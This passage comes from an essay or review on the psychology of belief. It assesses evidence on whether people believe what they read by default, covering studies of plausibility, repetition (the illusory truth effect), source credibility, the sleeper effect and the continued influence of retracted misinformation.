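Mandelbaum accepts that his theory doesn't match most people's experience of their own thinking. Anyone who thinks about the sentence "Dogs are made out of paper" seems to understand it without believing it for an instant. He answers that people cannot observe their own beliefs and instead infer them from the judgments they notice, such as the judgment that dogs are not made of paper. On his theory, a person who considers the sentence comes to believe it, rejects it at once and may be left believing both that dogs are made of paper and that they are not, with one belief far stronger than the other.

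Mandelbaum illustrates this with Fred, a thin man who is convinced that he has a beer gut. His friends assure him that he doesn't, and he sincerely agrees. But he still turns sideways in front of mirrors, buys baggy shirts and hesitates at the buffet. Mandelbaum argues that Fred believes both things, and that the belief about the gut is stronger because he has the thought every time he looks down. The example makes it plausible that people can hold contradictory beliefs. It does not show that thinking something is enough to believe it, because Fred also sees a bulge when he looks down, which gives him a reason to believe he has a gut.

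Whether the theory is true depends partly on what counts as a belief. For Mandelbaum, a belief must be able to combine with desires to cause behaviour and to serve as a premise in reasoning. He points to the robbery reports, where distracted readers used false details to choose longer or shorter prison terms. By his definition, the readers do seem to have believed those details. But they had failed to reject them, and the apparent beliefs lasted for minutes, so the result doesn't show whether people believe a false statement in the instant before they reject it.

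Some influences on judgment also fall short of this standard. Pantazi and her colleagues describe a study by Klaus Fiedler and others in which people who had been asked whether someone was aggressive later tended to rate that person as more aggressive, even if they had answered no. A Spinozan would say they believed it when they heard the question and never fully got rid of the belief. It is at least as likely that the question made them think of aggression, which affected their rating, and a change in ratings is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

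The claim that dogs are made of paper is a harder case still. Mandelbaum himself says such a belief is unlikely to cause any behaviour in the milliseconds before the person rejects it. It could still be a belief, because a state can have powers it never uses, just as a match that falls into a puddle before anyone strikes it was still a match. But the theory then needs evidence that the state had those powers. Mandelbaum suggests that people who consider the claim that all dogs carry deadly viruses should sweat slightly if they then meet a dog. Even that would not be enough, since people also sweat at horror films without believing them.

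Mandelbaum's best evidence that people cannot switch off their trust comes from a 1985 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback on each choice. They were warned beforehand that the feedback was false, but when asked afterwards how well they had done, they still gave estimates in line with it. Mandelbaum argues that if trust were a rule of thumb, people would drop it after such a warning. Peters replies that they may have forgotten to apply the warning, and that Mandelbaum describes the task as too fast for people to override the feedback. The experiment therefore cannot show what people do when they have time. The false feedback was also the only information participants had for estimating their scores.

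Peters argues that the experiments with tones and digits show that people accept statements under load, but not that they had already accepted them before the load began. A reader might stay neutral while she has attention to spare and accept a statement as true only when she runs out.

### What is left of the Spinozan account?

The evidence that false statements influence later judgment is good, and stronger now than in 1993. Gilbert's undistracted readers proposed prison terms that differed by one year, which Mandelbaum reports was not statistically significant, but Pantazi's group found a clear effect on undistracted people in three experiments. The claim that rejecting a statement takes more effort than accepting it has less support. It holds for some materials, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from belief and how much from guessing.

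No experiment shows that people must believe a statement in order to understand it. Students waiting to learn whether a statement was true did not respond as they did to true statements, and cognitive load can make people forget that a statement was true as well as that it was false. Neither finding refutes the claim, because its defenders allow for beliefs that are weak or vanish almost at once. But Gilbert's results were the main reason to accept such a surprising view, and they now have ordinary explanations. Porot and Mandelbaum, who defend the claim, also concede that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly and flexibly. It is hard to see what could distinguish someone who rejects a belief that quickly from someone who never formed it.

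These objections don't refute the truth default, but the Brussels students complicate it too. They knew before the story began which voice to distrust, so they had a reason to doubt each false detail as they heard it. They may well have doubted the speaker at the time, but a few minutes later they still held some of what she had said against the robber.

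## How does the plausibility of a claim affect belief?

In the Hopi study, Gilbert's group used nonsense words such as "twyrin" so that nobody could reject a sentence before seeing whether it was labeled true or false. But the nonsense words also removed plausibility, a cue that readers have for most of what they read. If people normally use that cue while they are still taking in a sentence, the study shows only how they respond without it.

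Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, argued that people use their knowledge of the world to check what they read as they read it. On their view, readers understand a sentence by building a mental model of the situation it describes, and they need that knowledge to build it. A reader of "Mountains are high" might picture a line of peaks on the horizon, although the sentence doesn't mention a horizon. As she adds each new piece, she checks it against the rest of the model and against whatever relevant knowledge comes to mind. Psychologists call this validation. Richter and colleagues held that it happens routinely and takes little effort, whereas Gilbert held that rejecting a statement is a later step that takes attention. Richter and colleagues also disagreed with Descartes, since a reader who needs her knowledge to build the model can't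 put off using it until she has finished.

### Soft soap and krypton

To test this, the researchers ran the Hopi procedure with real statements. Twelve students first judged 288 statements and rated how sure they were. The researchers then picked statements that the students confidently agreed on, such as "Perfume contains scents" (true) and "Soft soap is edible" (false). They also picked others that split the students evenly, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" (true) and "Toothpaste contains sulfur" (false).

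Thirty-six other students studied 96 of these statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On half the trials, a tone sounded while that word was on the screen, and the students had to press a key. Later they answered questions such as "Does perfume contain scents?" with a time limit of 1.4 to 2.4 seconds.

The tone cut correct answers from 55% to 45% for false statements that students knew little about. For false statements that contradicted something they knew well, the drop from 83% to 79% was not statistically significant. The tone made no difference to true statements of either kind. Gilbert's pattern therefore shrank when students knew a lot about the subject.

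This result is tentative because both tests were close to the significance threshold. The four-point fall narrowly missed significance (p works out at about .06), and the test of whether knowledge changed the effect of the tone narrowly reached it (about .049). Knowledge seems to weaken the effect of distraction, but the experiment cannot show that knowledge eliminates it.

A simpler explanation is that a student who knows soap isn't edible can answer correctly without remembering anything from the study phase. Richter and colleagues used time limits to address this. Between the longest and the shortest limit, correct answers fell from 90% to 69% for statements students knew about and from 59% to 31% for the others. The decline was mild only for well-known statements that students had already studied. It was steep for well-known statements that were new in the test, so Richter and colleagues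 concluded that students had checked the studied ones when they first read them. Students may instead have just read the studied statements faster the second time, but that should also have helped with studied statements they knew little about, such as those on krypton, and the decline for those was steep.

In a second experiment, 38 students read only statements that they could easily judge, and the computer gave no verdicts. The researchers asked half the students to remember whether each statement was true and the other half just to remember the statements. The instruction made no detectable difference, although the researchers had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. The tone made no difference either. Students answered 82% of the studied questions correctly with or without it, compared with 73% of the new ones.

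Reading a false statement once, without being told it was false, raised correct rejections from 65% to 78%. In Gilbert's glark study, reading a false sentence without judging it lowered correct rejections. The two procedures differ in several ways, including the time limit, but the most obvious difference is how much the students already knew. Someone who reads "Soft soap is edible" has a lifetime's experience of soap, while Gilbert's students had learned about glarks only a few minutes earlier.

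How easily people reject a claim may also depend on what they can put in its place. Richter and colleagues give the example "Fire trucks are green", which a reader can replace at once with a picture of a red fire truck. A reader can tell that "Apple trees bloom in December" is probably wrong, but may not know the right month and so has only a vague replacement, such as "sometime in spring". A reader who rejects the claim that a stranger walks to work barefoot has nothing in particular to picture instead, which may be why distraction led to errors with statements of this kind in the study by Hasson's group.

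### A spelling test

Students who are learning statements for a test may check them on purpose, so Richter and colleagues tested whether people also check what they read when they have no reason to. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. People are slow to say "red" when they see the word "green" in red ink, because they can't help reading the word. In the new version, called the epistemic Stroop task, people judged spelling, and the researchers tested whether they noticed involuntarily that a sentence was false.

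One of the true statements in the group's materials was "Epidemics are dangerous". Suppose a student sees a false counterpart, "Epidemics are harmless", one word at a time, with the words three-quarters of a second apart. Four-tenths of a second after "harmless" appears, she hears a tone and has to press "yes" if that word is spelled correctly and "no" if it isn't. The correct response is "yes", whether or not the sentence is true. But if she has noticed that the sentence is false, she already leans towards "no" and takes longer to press "yes". On other trials the tone follows the first or second word, so she can't pay attention only to the last one.

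The researchers ran the task twice, with 32 students and then with 37. The second time they showed the words faster, at 0.3 or 0.6 seconds each. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| | Correct spelling (answer "yes") | Spelling mistake (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| First run, true sentence | 744 | 682 |
| First run, false sentence | 893 | 729 |
| Second run, true sentence | 697 | 758 |
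| Second run, false sentence | 912 | 790 |

In the first run, a false sentence delayed "yes" by 149 milliseconds and "no" by 46. If falsity had merely surprised or confused the students, it should have slowed both answers about equally. In the second run, students were also slower to answer "no" than "yes" after a true sentence. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in response times associated with an effect after setting aside the other effects. For the interaction between a sentence's truth and the required answer, it was .31 in the first run and .38 in the second, far above the .06 or so that counts as medium.

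The delays were not explained by how closely the words in a sentence are associated, for example "epidemics" with "harmless" or "dangerous". The researchers estimated these associations from large collections of text and found no average difference between true and false sentences. Later versions of the task have used other material, including audio-visual material, and Wertgen, Richter and Rouet regard the results as strong evidence that people routinely validate information.

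People may not need to recall the right answer to notice that a sentence is wrong. Weil and Mudrik (2019), in *Detecting falsehood relies on mismatch detection between sentence components*, asked whether people compare a sentence with the correct answer or notice that its parts don't fit together, and concluded that they rely on the mismatch. Someone who has forgotten when apple trees bloom could therefore still notice that "December" and "blossom" clash, but this would not help them detect a false sentence whose parts fit together well.

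These results do not rule out a brief initial belief. In the first run, more than a second passed between the last word of a false sentence and the average "yes", which is enough time to believe something and then reject it. Richter and colleagues wrote that their experiments "certainly do not falsify" Gilbert's model, and that their data could not settle whether people understand a statement before they check it. Their results do count against his claim that checking is optional and takes effort. The truth of the sentence affected the students' responses even though they were judging spelling and had no reason to care whether epidemics are dangerous.

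### Can the French marry the dead?

Most new claims are unlike both twyrins and soft soap. Someone who hears that you can marry a dead person in France has probably never thought about it, but she is likely to find it odd. Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi study with real-world claims that were new to the participants, some plausible and some implausible. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Participants learned that a claim was true, learned that it was false or received no verdict, and they had to memorise five random digits while taking in the verdict.

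On Gilbert's account, people distracted in this way should mistake false claims for true ones more often than the reverse, however strange the claims are. This truth bias appeared with plausible claims but not with implausible ones. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, an early report of the work, said that the effect "swaps" for implausible claims. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, describe the reversal more cautiously as a weaker trend in the averages. The argument against Gilbert doesn't depend on the reversal, because his account predicts a truth bias for every kind of claim and there was none for implausible claims.

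Vorms and colleagues concluded that people seem to encode implausible claims as false from the start. But they inferred this from people's later answers, and someone who has forgotten whether an implausible claim was true or false may guess "false" regardless of how they first encoded it.

Ford and Nadarevic tested this with 328 people in the United States. Participants read each claim for four seconds, then saw a verdict or a question mark. They had no second task. After some arithmetic, they had to say whether they had seen each claim before and, if so, what verdict had come with it. The implausible claims were only mildly implausible, with an average pretest rating of 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 7.1 for the plausible ones. They included the true claim that marrying a dead person is legal in France and the false claim that flushing the toilet at night is illegal in Switzerland.

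Whether the pattern appeared again depended on the scoring. The researchers had planned to count correct verdicts only among claims that people recognised, and on that measure plausibility made no significant difference to how well people did on true and false verdicts (p = .135). The difference was significant when they counted correct verdicts among all the claims, as Vorms and colleagues had done (p = .005). People did better on "true" than on "false" verdicts for plausible claims, and slightly but not significantly worse for implausible ones.

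Ford and Nadarevic then used a multinomial model to separate memory from guessing. The last column of the table applies to people who recognised a claim, forgot its verdict and guessed that it had been either "true" or "false".

| | Remembered the claim | Remembered the verdict | Guessed "true" rather than "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, verdict "true" | 75% | 73% | 54% |
| Plausible, verdict "false" | 70% | 76% | 54% |
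| Implausible, verdict "true" | 75% | 77% | 29% |
| Implausible, verdict "false" | 79% | 62% | 29% |

People remembered a verdict of true or false better when it conflicted with the claim's plausibility. The difference was large for implausible claims (77% for those judged true, 62% for those judged false) and small for plausible ones. Few people are surprised to learn that an implausible claim is false, such as the claim that the Swiss can't flush their toilets at night. Learning that the French can marry the dead is surprising, and the surprise may help people remember that it is true.

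People remembered the verdicts on implausible claims better when the verdict was "true", but they did about equally well with either verdict because they guessed "false" so often. The model's combined estimates give about 63% correct for implausible claims with the verdict "true" and 64% for those with the verdict "false". If people had guessed "true" and "false" equally often, the same estimates would give about 66% and 60%. People also remembered the implausible claims better when the verdict was "false", which helped because they could not give the right verdict on a claim they said they had never seen.

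This weakens the conclusion about first encoding, because the answers that seemed to show that people encode implausible claims as false may reflect guesses they made during the test. Ford and Nadarevic did not distract anyone, so their results don't show exactly how much guessing contributed under the digit task, but there is no obvious reason why distracted people would guess less.

The same objection applies to Gilbert, who inferred from distracted people's answers that they had first encoded every sentence as true. If such answers do reveal the first encoding, the implausible claims show that it isn't always "true". If they mostly reflect guesses, neither the new experiment nor the original Hopi study shows how people first encode a statement. A Spinozan can still say that people briefly believed the implausible claims and rejected them before the digits appeared. That is possible, but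 it would mean that plausibility affected belief quickly and that the Hopi design can't provide evidence of the brief initial belief.

Guesses also depend on expectations unrelated to a claim's content. Ford and Nadarevic describe an experiment in which Nadarevic and Bell gave some people mostly "true" verdicts on advertising claims and others mostly "false" ones. Those who saw mostly "false" verdicts were better at identifying claims labelled "false" than claims labelled "true". Gilbert's group had imagined such a reversal in a propagandist's audience, but in this experiment, according to the model, it came from guessing.

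### Repetition

Repeating a claim can also make it seem more true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment described in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people rated a mix of new and repeated statements. They rated the repeated ones as more valid, whether or not they were true. *An overview of TED* describes a database of 56 studies of the effect, with 12,002 participants.

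The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. People read a sentence more easily the second time and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. They are also more inclined to believe statements that are easier to take in because they are printed in high contrast, use concrete rather than abstract language, or rhyme. Relying on ease is reasonable if most of what people hear is true, since a familiar statement is then probably true, but repetition makes false statements easier to read too.

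In a rival explanation, people judge a statement by how many related ideas it brings to mind and how well those ideas fit together, rather than by a feeling of ease. Reading a statement links its ideas in memory, so the statement seems more coherent the next time. Repetition would then make a claim more plausible directly, by changing the memories the reader compares it with.

Repeating a claim can make it seem truer even to people whose knowledge contradicts it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite several experiments that found this effect. In one, people read that the Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant of Greek mythology. Those who read it twice rated it as truer than those who read it once, even among people who later showed that they knew the giant was the cyclops. Mattavelli and colleagues add that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects them.

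This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people routinely check what they read, since Richter and colleagues expected the checking to miss some errors. Readers check a claim only against relevant knowledge that they are sure of and can recall easily. A reader may immediately notice the error in a claim that soap is edible, but have to search her memory for the name of a mythical giant. The Minotaur is also a monster from Greek mythology, so a sentence that gives the giant that name contains no obvious mismatch.

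In an experiment published in 2018, repetition did not increase belief in statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", which suggested that extreme implausibility might protect people from its effect. The following year, psychologists used a simulation to show that this result could occur even if repetition affected every statement equally. Each simulated reader had a sense of how true a statement was, which varied randomly around the statement's plausibility, and called the statement "true" if that sense exceeded 0.5. Repetition raised it by a fixed amount, which could still leave it below 0.5 for a very implausible statement.

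Suppose the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and repetition adds 0.2 to perceived plausibility. For a statement with a plausibility of 0.5, which is on the dividing line, the share of readers who answer "true" rises from 50% to about 66%. For an absurd statement with a plausibility of −1, it rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%, which no ordinary experiment would detect. Repetition raises the perceived plausibility of both statements equally, but the absurd one starts so far below the line that almost nobody changes their answer. Very plausible statements also show little change, because nearly everyone already accepts them.

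The psychologists then ran a preregistered experiment with 503 people and 80 statements, which ranged from the absurd to the obvious. Participants first rated how interesting 40 of the statements were, then judged whether each of the 80 was true. They judged 52% of the repeated statements true, compared with 48% of the new ones. The effect was largest for statements of middling plausibility and shrank towards both extremes, as expected if repetition increases the perceived truth of every statement by the same amount.

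This is only indirect evidence that the effect is equal at every level of plausibility. The experiment found almost no visible change for the most absurd statements, and only the simulation suggests a hidden one. The analysis also used the average plausibility of each statement, although a statement that most people find absurd may seem reasonable to some. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) provides more direct evidence, finding that repetition did increase the perceived truth of highly implausible statements.

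Four percentage points is a small change, and in the same experiment a statement's plausibility had a much larger effect on whether people accepted it. One repetition will not persuade many people that the earth is square. Repetition matters more for claims of middling plausibility, where a small change in belief can change the answer.

### Does hurry make repetition more powerful?

If people rely on how easy a statement is to process when they have no time to think, a deadline should increase the effect of repetition. Researchers in Mannheim tested this with 70 students and obscure trivia, such as how long a wombat takes to digest a meal. The students first read 80 statements and guessed whether a man or a woman had written each one. They then judged 80 statements, half of which they had already seen, as true or false. After three seconds of reading, some had 650 milliseconds to answer,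 while the others could take as long as they liked and were told to think carefully.

Students called 61% of the repeated statements true and 51% of the new ones. The deadline did not change that gap, perhaps because students knew too little about wombats for more thought to help. Fast readers may also have made up their minds in the three seconds before the deadline began.

The hurried students also did not call more statements true overall. A Spinozan, who holds that people believe everything they read and need time to reject it, would expect a deadline to leave more beliefs in place only where people have some reason to reject a statement. These students had very little information to judge by.

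### False claims that fit

The Mannheim students called 61% of the false statements true, but only 52% of the true ones. The researchers had chosen statements that were hard to judge, so the result can't be generalized to all trivia. But it does show that readers' sense of what is likely can mislead them. They may reject the true claim that you can marry a dead person in France and accept the false claim that Dubai has more skyscrapers than any other city, which was one of Ford and Nadarevic's plausible claims.

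A false belief can make later false claims seem more plausible. Once a reader has a coherent model of a situation, she checks new information against that model as well as the rest of her knowledge. Richter and colleagues point to experiments in which people kept using false information after it was corrected, particularly if the information had supplied a cause for later events. For example, a reader who wrongly believes that faulty wiring caused a fire will find a false report that the building had failed an electrical inspection more plausible than she should.

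Even if the traveller starts with no mistaken beliefs, she may see nothing wrong with a false answer. If the stranger at the station says "Platform 4" when the Edinburgh train leaves from Platform 7, she has no reason to think either platform likelier, so thinking longer about his answer wouldn't reveal the mistake. She would need to check the departures board or have some reason to doubt the stranger.

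## How does the credibility of the source affect belief?

The traveller who hears "Platform 4" can't tell from the words whether they are right, but she can see who said them. A man in a railway uniform is more likely to know where the Edinburgh train leaves from than a man frowning at a map. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how much the source affects belief by giving people the same message from different sources.

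### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran an experiment in a history class at Yale. The students filled in what they thought was a national opinion survey. It asked, among other things, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine and how far the students trusted various people and publications. Five days later, the senior experimenter came in as a guest lecturer and had them read four short articles on current topics. The article on submarines ended with the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. In the survey, about 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

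Sixty-one students attended every session, which gave the researchers 122 readings of articles from trusted sources and 122 from distrusted ones. They counted the readings after which a student's opinion had moved towards the article's position and subtracted those after which it had moved away. The net gain was 28 readings (23.0%) for trusted sources and 8 (6.6%) for distrusted ones. The gap varied a good deal by topic. On submarines the figures were 36% and zero, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist won over one more student than *Fortune* magazine did.

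The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of the quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss summed up the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". This looks like understanding without accepting, which the Spinozan account rules out. But the students gave their opinions after reading all four articles, so they had time to believe *Pravda* and then change their minds. Each article also named its source at the end, so most students had presumably understood the argument before they knew whose it was.

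Later studies mostly agree that credible sources persuade people more. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reached that conclusion after reviewing five decades of research, but also found conditions in which credibility made a source less persuasive. An earlier meta-analysis, *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that the source explained 9% of the variance on average. That figure covers only studies that reported significant findings, and leaving out the rest makes an effect look larger than it is.

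Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 sets of results from 4,502 people. Immediately after the message, people who heard the more credible source were more persuaded on average, by 0.42 standard deviations, or 0.35 by a method that gives more weight to large studies. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who heard the more credible source would be more persuaded than one who heard the less credible source about six times in ten. In a few sets of results, the less credible source was more persuasive.

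### When does the source matter most?

A common view is that people rely on the source when they are unable or unwilling to think about the message. Chaiken (1980) cited another psychologist's description of the "lazy organism", who accepts or rejects a message because of its source "without really absorbing the arguments used". Kumkale and his co-authors thought that reliance on the source also depends on whether people already have an opinion. Someone with an opinion on capital punishment can rely on it, even when tired or bored, and so has less use for the speaker's credentials. They therefore sorted the studies by whether participants were likely to have an opinion already and how much they were likely to know. The table gives the credible source's advantage in standard deviations.

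| | Immediately | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

How much people knew reliably changed the immediate effect only among those without a prior opinion. However, these are comparisons between studies, and coders used the topic and the researchers' comments to estimate how much people knew. The people without a prior opinion read about topics such as a fictitious product or peace talks between two unfamiliar countries, and these messages may differ in other ways from arguments about capital punishment.

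Rouet, Ros and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Source Information Help?*, avoided this problem by varying what readers knew within a single experiment. They gave 102 students statements that were clearly true ("James Bond is an English spy"), clearly false ("James Bond is a female character") or hard to judge ("James Bond is an orphan"). Each statement came from either a competent source, such as a producer of spy films, or a less competent one, such as a French wine maker. The students had to judge each statement true or false.

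The students accepted 70% of the uncertain statements from competent sources and 50% of those from less competent ones. For statements they could judge for themselves, the gap was only about 6 points. Some of this contrast would appear even if a competent source made every statement seem truer by the same amount, because the same increase changes acceptance rates less when they are already close to 0% or 100%. But by the kind of calculation psychologists used for repeated statements, an effect strong enough to raise acceptance from 50% to 70% would also raise it from 14% to about 29% for clearly false statements. It actually rose to about 20%, so the students seem to have given the source less weight when they knew the answer.

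Students picked the right source from four options about 75% of the time for every kind of statement. Rouet and colleagues had also expected them to remember the sources of uncertain statements better, since they had more reason to pay attention to those sources. Students seem to have noticed sources such as the wine maker even when they didn't need them.

### An expert who gets it wrong

A speaker's expertise can also make a claim less plausible. In one of Wertgen and Richter's stories, Sandra takes her children to a planetarium and tells them that the sun is the biggest planet in the solar system. Some readers had learned that Sandra knew a lot about astronomy, and others that she knew almost nothing. Readers of 35 such stories rated false claims slightly less plausible when they came from an expert than from a non-expert (2.41 against 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 7). They rated true claims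 more plausible when they came from an expert (5.72 against 5.00).

It is strange that readers found a claim less plausible when it came from an expert. If anything, hearing an astronomer call the sun a planet should give a reader slightly more reason to wonder whether it is one. Readers may have been rating how well the remark suited the character, since they would expect a mistake from someone ignorant more than from an expert. The pattern remained when Wertgen and Richter controlled for how comprehensible and meaningful readers found each story, but those ratings may not measure whether a remark is in character.

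Wertgen and Richter write in their abstract that readers also rated the expert as less credible than the non-expert after a false claim, but their results don't show this. A false claim lowered both speakers' credibility ratings by about two points out of seven. The averages they report work out to about 3.6 for experts who were wrong and about 2.3 for non-experts who were wrong. Non-experts who were right scored about 4.3, higher than experts who were wrong, so readers judged the speakers more by what they said than by how the story had introduced them.

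A second group of 59 people read the stories one sentence at a time. They spent 3.86 seconds on a false claim when an expert made it and 3.67 seconds when a non-expert did, and they also took about 0.16 seconds longer to read the next sentence after the expert's claim. The speaker's expertise made no reliable difference to reading times for true claims. These readers only had to understand the stories and answer occasional questions about other stories, so they apparently used what they knew about the speaker without being told to judge her.

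### Wolves in the yard

An earlier experiment by Foy and colleagues (2017) found the opposite, that a credible source made an odd claim easier to read rather than harder. In one of their stories, a party guest who is either sober or on drugs reports wolves in the yard. According to Wertgen and Richter, people read such reports faster when the speaker was trustworthy, and the difference was clearest in the sentence after the report.

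Wertgen and Richter suspected that the claims were the reason. An expert can't persuade readers that the sun is a planet, because they already know it isn't. But a sober witness gives them some reason to think there might be wolves in a fictional yard, since they don't know what is there. Wertgen, Richter and Rouet (2021), in *The Role of Source Credibility in the Validation of Information*, tested this by adding moderately implausible claims, which they took from common wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Participants judged only 63% of these correctly, compared with 94% of the blatant falsehoods.

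As expected, the effect of expertise depended on the kind of claim. If the speaker was an expert, people read the next sentence 87 milliseconds faster after a somewhat implausible claim, but 96 milliseconds more slowly after a blatant falsehood. These differences are small, since the sentence took about 2.7 seconds to read. When the same people rated the claims about four days later on average, expertise raised their ratings of true claims and lowered their ratings of blatant falsehoods. It made no reliable difference to their ratings of the claims in between, where it should have helped most and where Rouet's group had found its largest effect.

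In the 2021 experiment, a claim's plausibility affected how long people took to read it, but the source's expertise had no detectable effect. Wertgen and colleagues concluded that readers check a claim against their knowledge first and consider the source afterwards. But in the 2020 experiment, expertise affected how people read the false claims themselves, so the order is uncertain. Neither result shows whether readers briefly believed the claim before rejecting it.

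Readers may also pay little attention to the source. Wertgen and Richter describe four experiments by Sparks and Rapp in which people read an interview with someone the text presented as either honest or dishonest. The interviewee's comments about another character implied a trait, such as being messy, and readers later learned how that character behaved. In the first three experiments, the interviewee's honesty had little influence on reading. It mattered only when the experimenters asked readers to judge what the character was likely to do.

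Plenty of people are messy, so perhaps nothing in these stories prompted readers to wonder about the speaker. Readers do seem to wonder about the speaker when claims conflict. Braasch and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read two-sentence news items in which, for instance, an art critic and a lighting technician either agreed or disagreed about an opera. When the sources disagreed, readers spent longer looking at who had said what and mentioned the sources more often in their summaries.

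### What if people forget who said it?

Hovland and Weiss tested the Yale students again four weeks after the lecture. The net gain for trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points to 12.3%, while the net gain for distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points to 14.0%. Psychologists call this delayed rise in the persuasiveness of a doubtful source's message a sleeper effect. Hovland and two other colleagues had seen something similar among soldiers who watched an Army orientation film. The rise at Yale was modest, at nine net converts out of 122 readings, and students' drift away from what the trusted sources had told them closed more of the gap.

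One explanation is that people forget the source faster than the message. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source's position beforehand, 93% could name the source immediately after reading, but only 55% could four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss argued that the source only had to stop coming to mind when the students thought about submarines, even if they had not forgotten it altogether.

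In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, people could still take a source's credibility into account three weeks after hearing a message if they were reminded who had delivered it. According to figures from Kumkale and colleagues, the credible source's initial advantage in persuading people was 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later, it had risen to 0.75 among participants who got the reminder and fallen to 0.02 among those who did not.

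Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that the sleeper effect occurs only when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them make a strong impression at first. This makes sense, because weak arguments have little power to persuade people later, and a weak reason for doubt does little to stop people from being persuaded immediately. The effect was also stronger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for doubt after the message rather than before it.

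That last condition suggests that readers who know the source from the start can discount its arguments as they read, while those who learn it afterward have already absorbed them. But knowing early doesn't fully protect people. The Brussels students who heard the robbery reports knew from the start which voice to distrust, yet the false details read in that voice still influenced them.

### Retracted news

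A retraction also gives people a reason to doubt a claim they have already taken in, but the reason concerns the claim itself rather than the person who made it. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a story that named a suspect in a jewellery theft and later gave him an alibi. They went on treating him as guilty, and forgetting cannot explain this, because nearly all of them could recall the alibi. Psychologists call this effect the continued influence of misinformation.

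Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues (2005), in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, looked for the same thing in news of the Iraq war. In April and May 2003 they questioned 872 people at universities in the United States, Australia and Germany about true events, invented events, and events that the news had reported as fact and later corrected. One of the corrected reports was that Iraqi forces had executed allied prisoners of war.

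The most useful answers came from people who remembered a report and knew it had since been corrected. Of these, the 50 Germans tended to think the reports were false, while the 62 Americans tended, by a wide margin, to think they were true. The 29 Australians answered much like the Germans but were too few for a firm conclusion.

Lewandowsky and colleagues attributed the difference to suspicion. Americans rated the importance of destroying weapons of mass destruction as a reason for the war at 3.14 out of 4 on average, while Germans rated it at 1.96. Across the three countries, people who doubted this official reason were more inclined to disbelieve a report they knew had been corrected. Germans and Australians also disbelieved such reports somewhat more than their suspicion alone could explain. Suspicion had a similar effect in experiments with mock juries. Jurors often use inadmissible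 evidence even when told to disregard it, but not if the judge suggests that somebody introduced it to manipulate them.

Plausibility could also explain much of the Iraq result. Besides the executions, the reports that were later corrected described the capture of an Iraqi general, the surrender of an Iraqi division and a civilian uprising against the ruling party's militia. All four fitted the coalition's account of the war, so people who supported the war may have found them easy to believe and the corrections less convincing. The researchers did not vary people's suspicion and could not separate it from support for the war.

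Another explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap. If the suspect has an alibi, readers no longer know who took the jewellery, and they can still use the original story to fill in the answer. When Johnson and Seifert's story ended with somebody else's arrest, readers stopped inferring that the first suspect was guilty. Similarly, readers can easily reject the green fire truck because they know what colour it should be instead.

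These results don't favour the Spinozan account over its rivals, because the first reports came from ordinary news sources, and under any of the three accounts readers could have accepted them before the correction appeared. The results do show that people may go on using a claim even when they know it has lost its support.

### Is the source a default or a tie-breaker?

If people trust every speaker until they have a reason not to, naming a distrusted source should make them believe a message less, but naming a trusted one should make no difference. Hovland and Weiss thought most of their effect came from students rejecting the distrusted sources. But they acknowledged that they had no neutral source for comparison. The experiments with Sandra and the wine maker had none either, so these studies cannot show whether expertise raises belief or ignorance lowers it.

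Foy's stories come closer to an answer because they show what readers expected next. After an untrustworthy guest reported wolves, people read on faster when a sober guest then saw only a few friends in the yard than when he, too, saw wolves. They had evidently not believed the first guest. After an ordinary claim, such as that it was raining, they read a confirmation faster than a contradiction, whoever had made the claim. Readers seem to have accepted ordinary claims from anyone, but odd ones only from someone they trusted.

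This fits a truth default in which an odd claim is enough to make people wonder about the speaker. Rouet's students fit it less well, because they accepted uncertain statements only half the time from sources with no obvious motive to lie, such as a wine maker talking about James Bond. But the students had to judge every statement, and Sparks and Rapp's readers also began to use the source when asked for a judgment. When people deliberately judge a claim, credibility matters mainly if they can't settle the claim from their own knowledge. People who are just reading may not consider the source at all unless something seems wrong.

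Probability theory has a formula for combining the reliability of a source with the plausibility of a claim, but the traveller is unlikely to use it, even roughly. "Platform 4" sounds reasonable, so she will probably set off without thinking much about the man's map, unless another passenger tells her "Platform 7".

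## Is believing by default a mistake?

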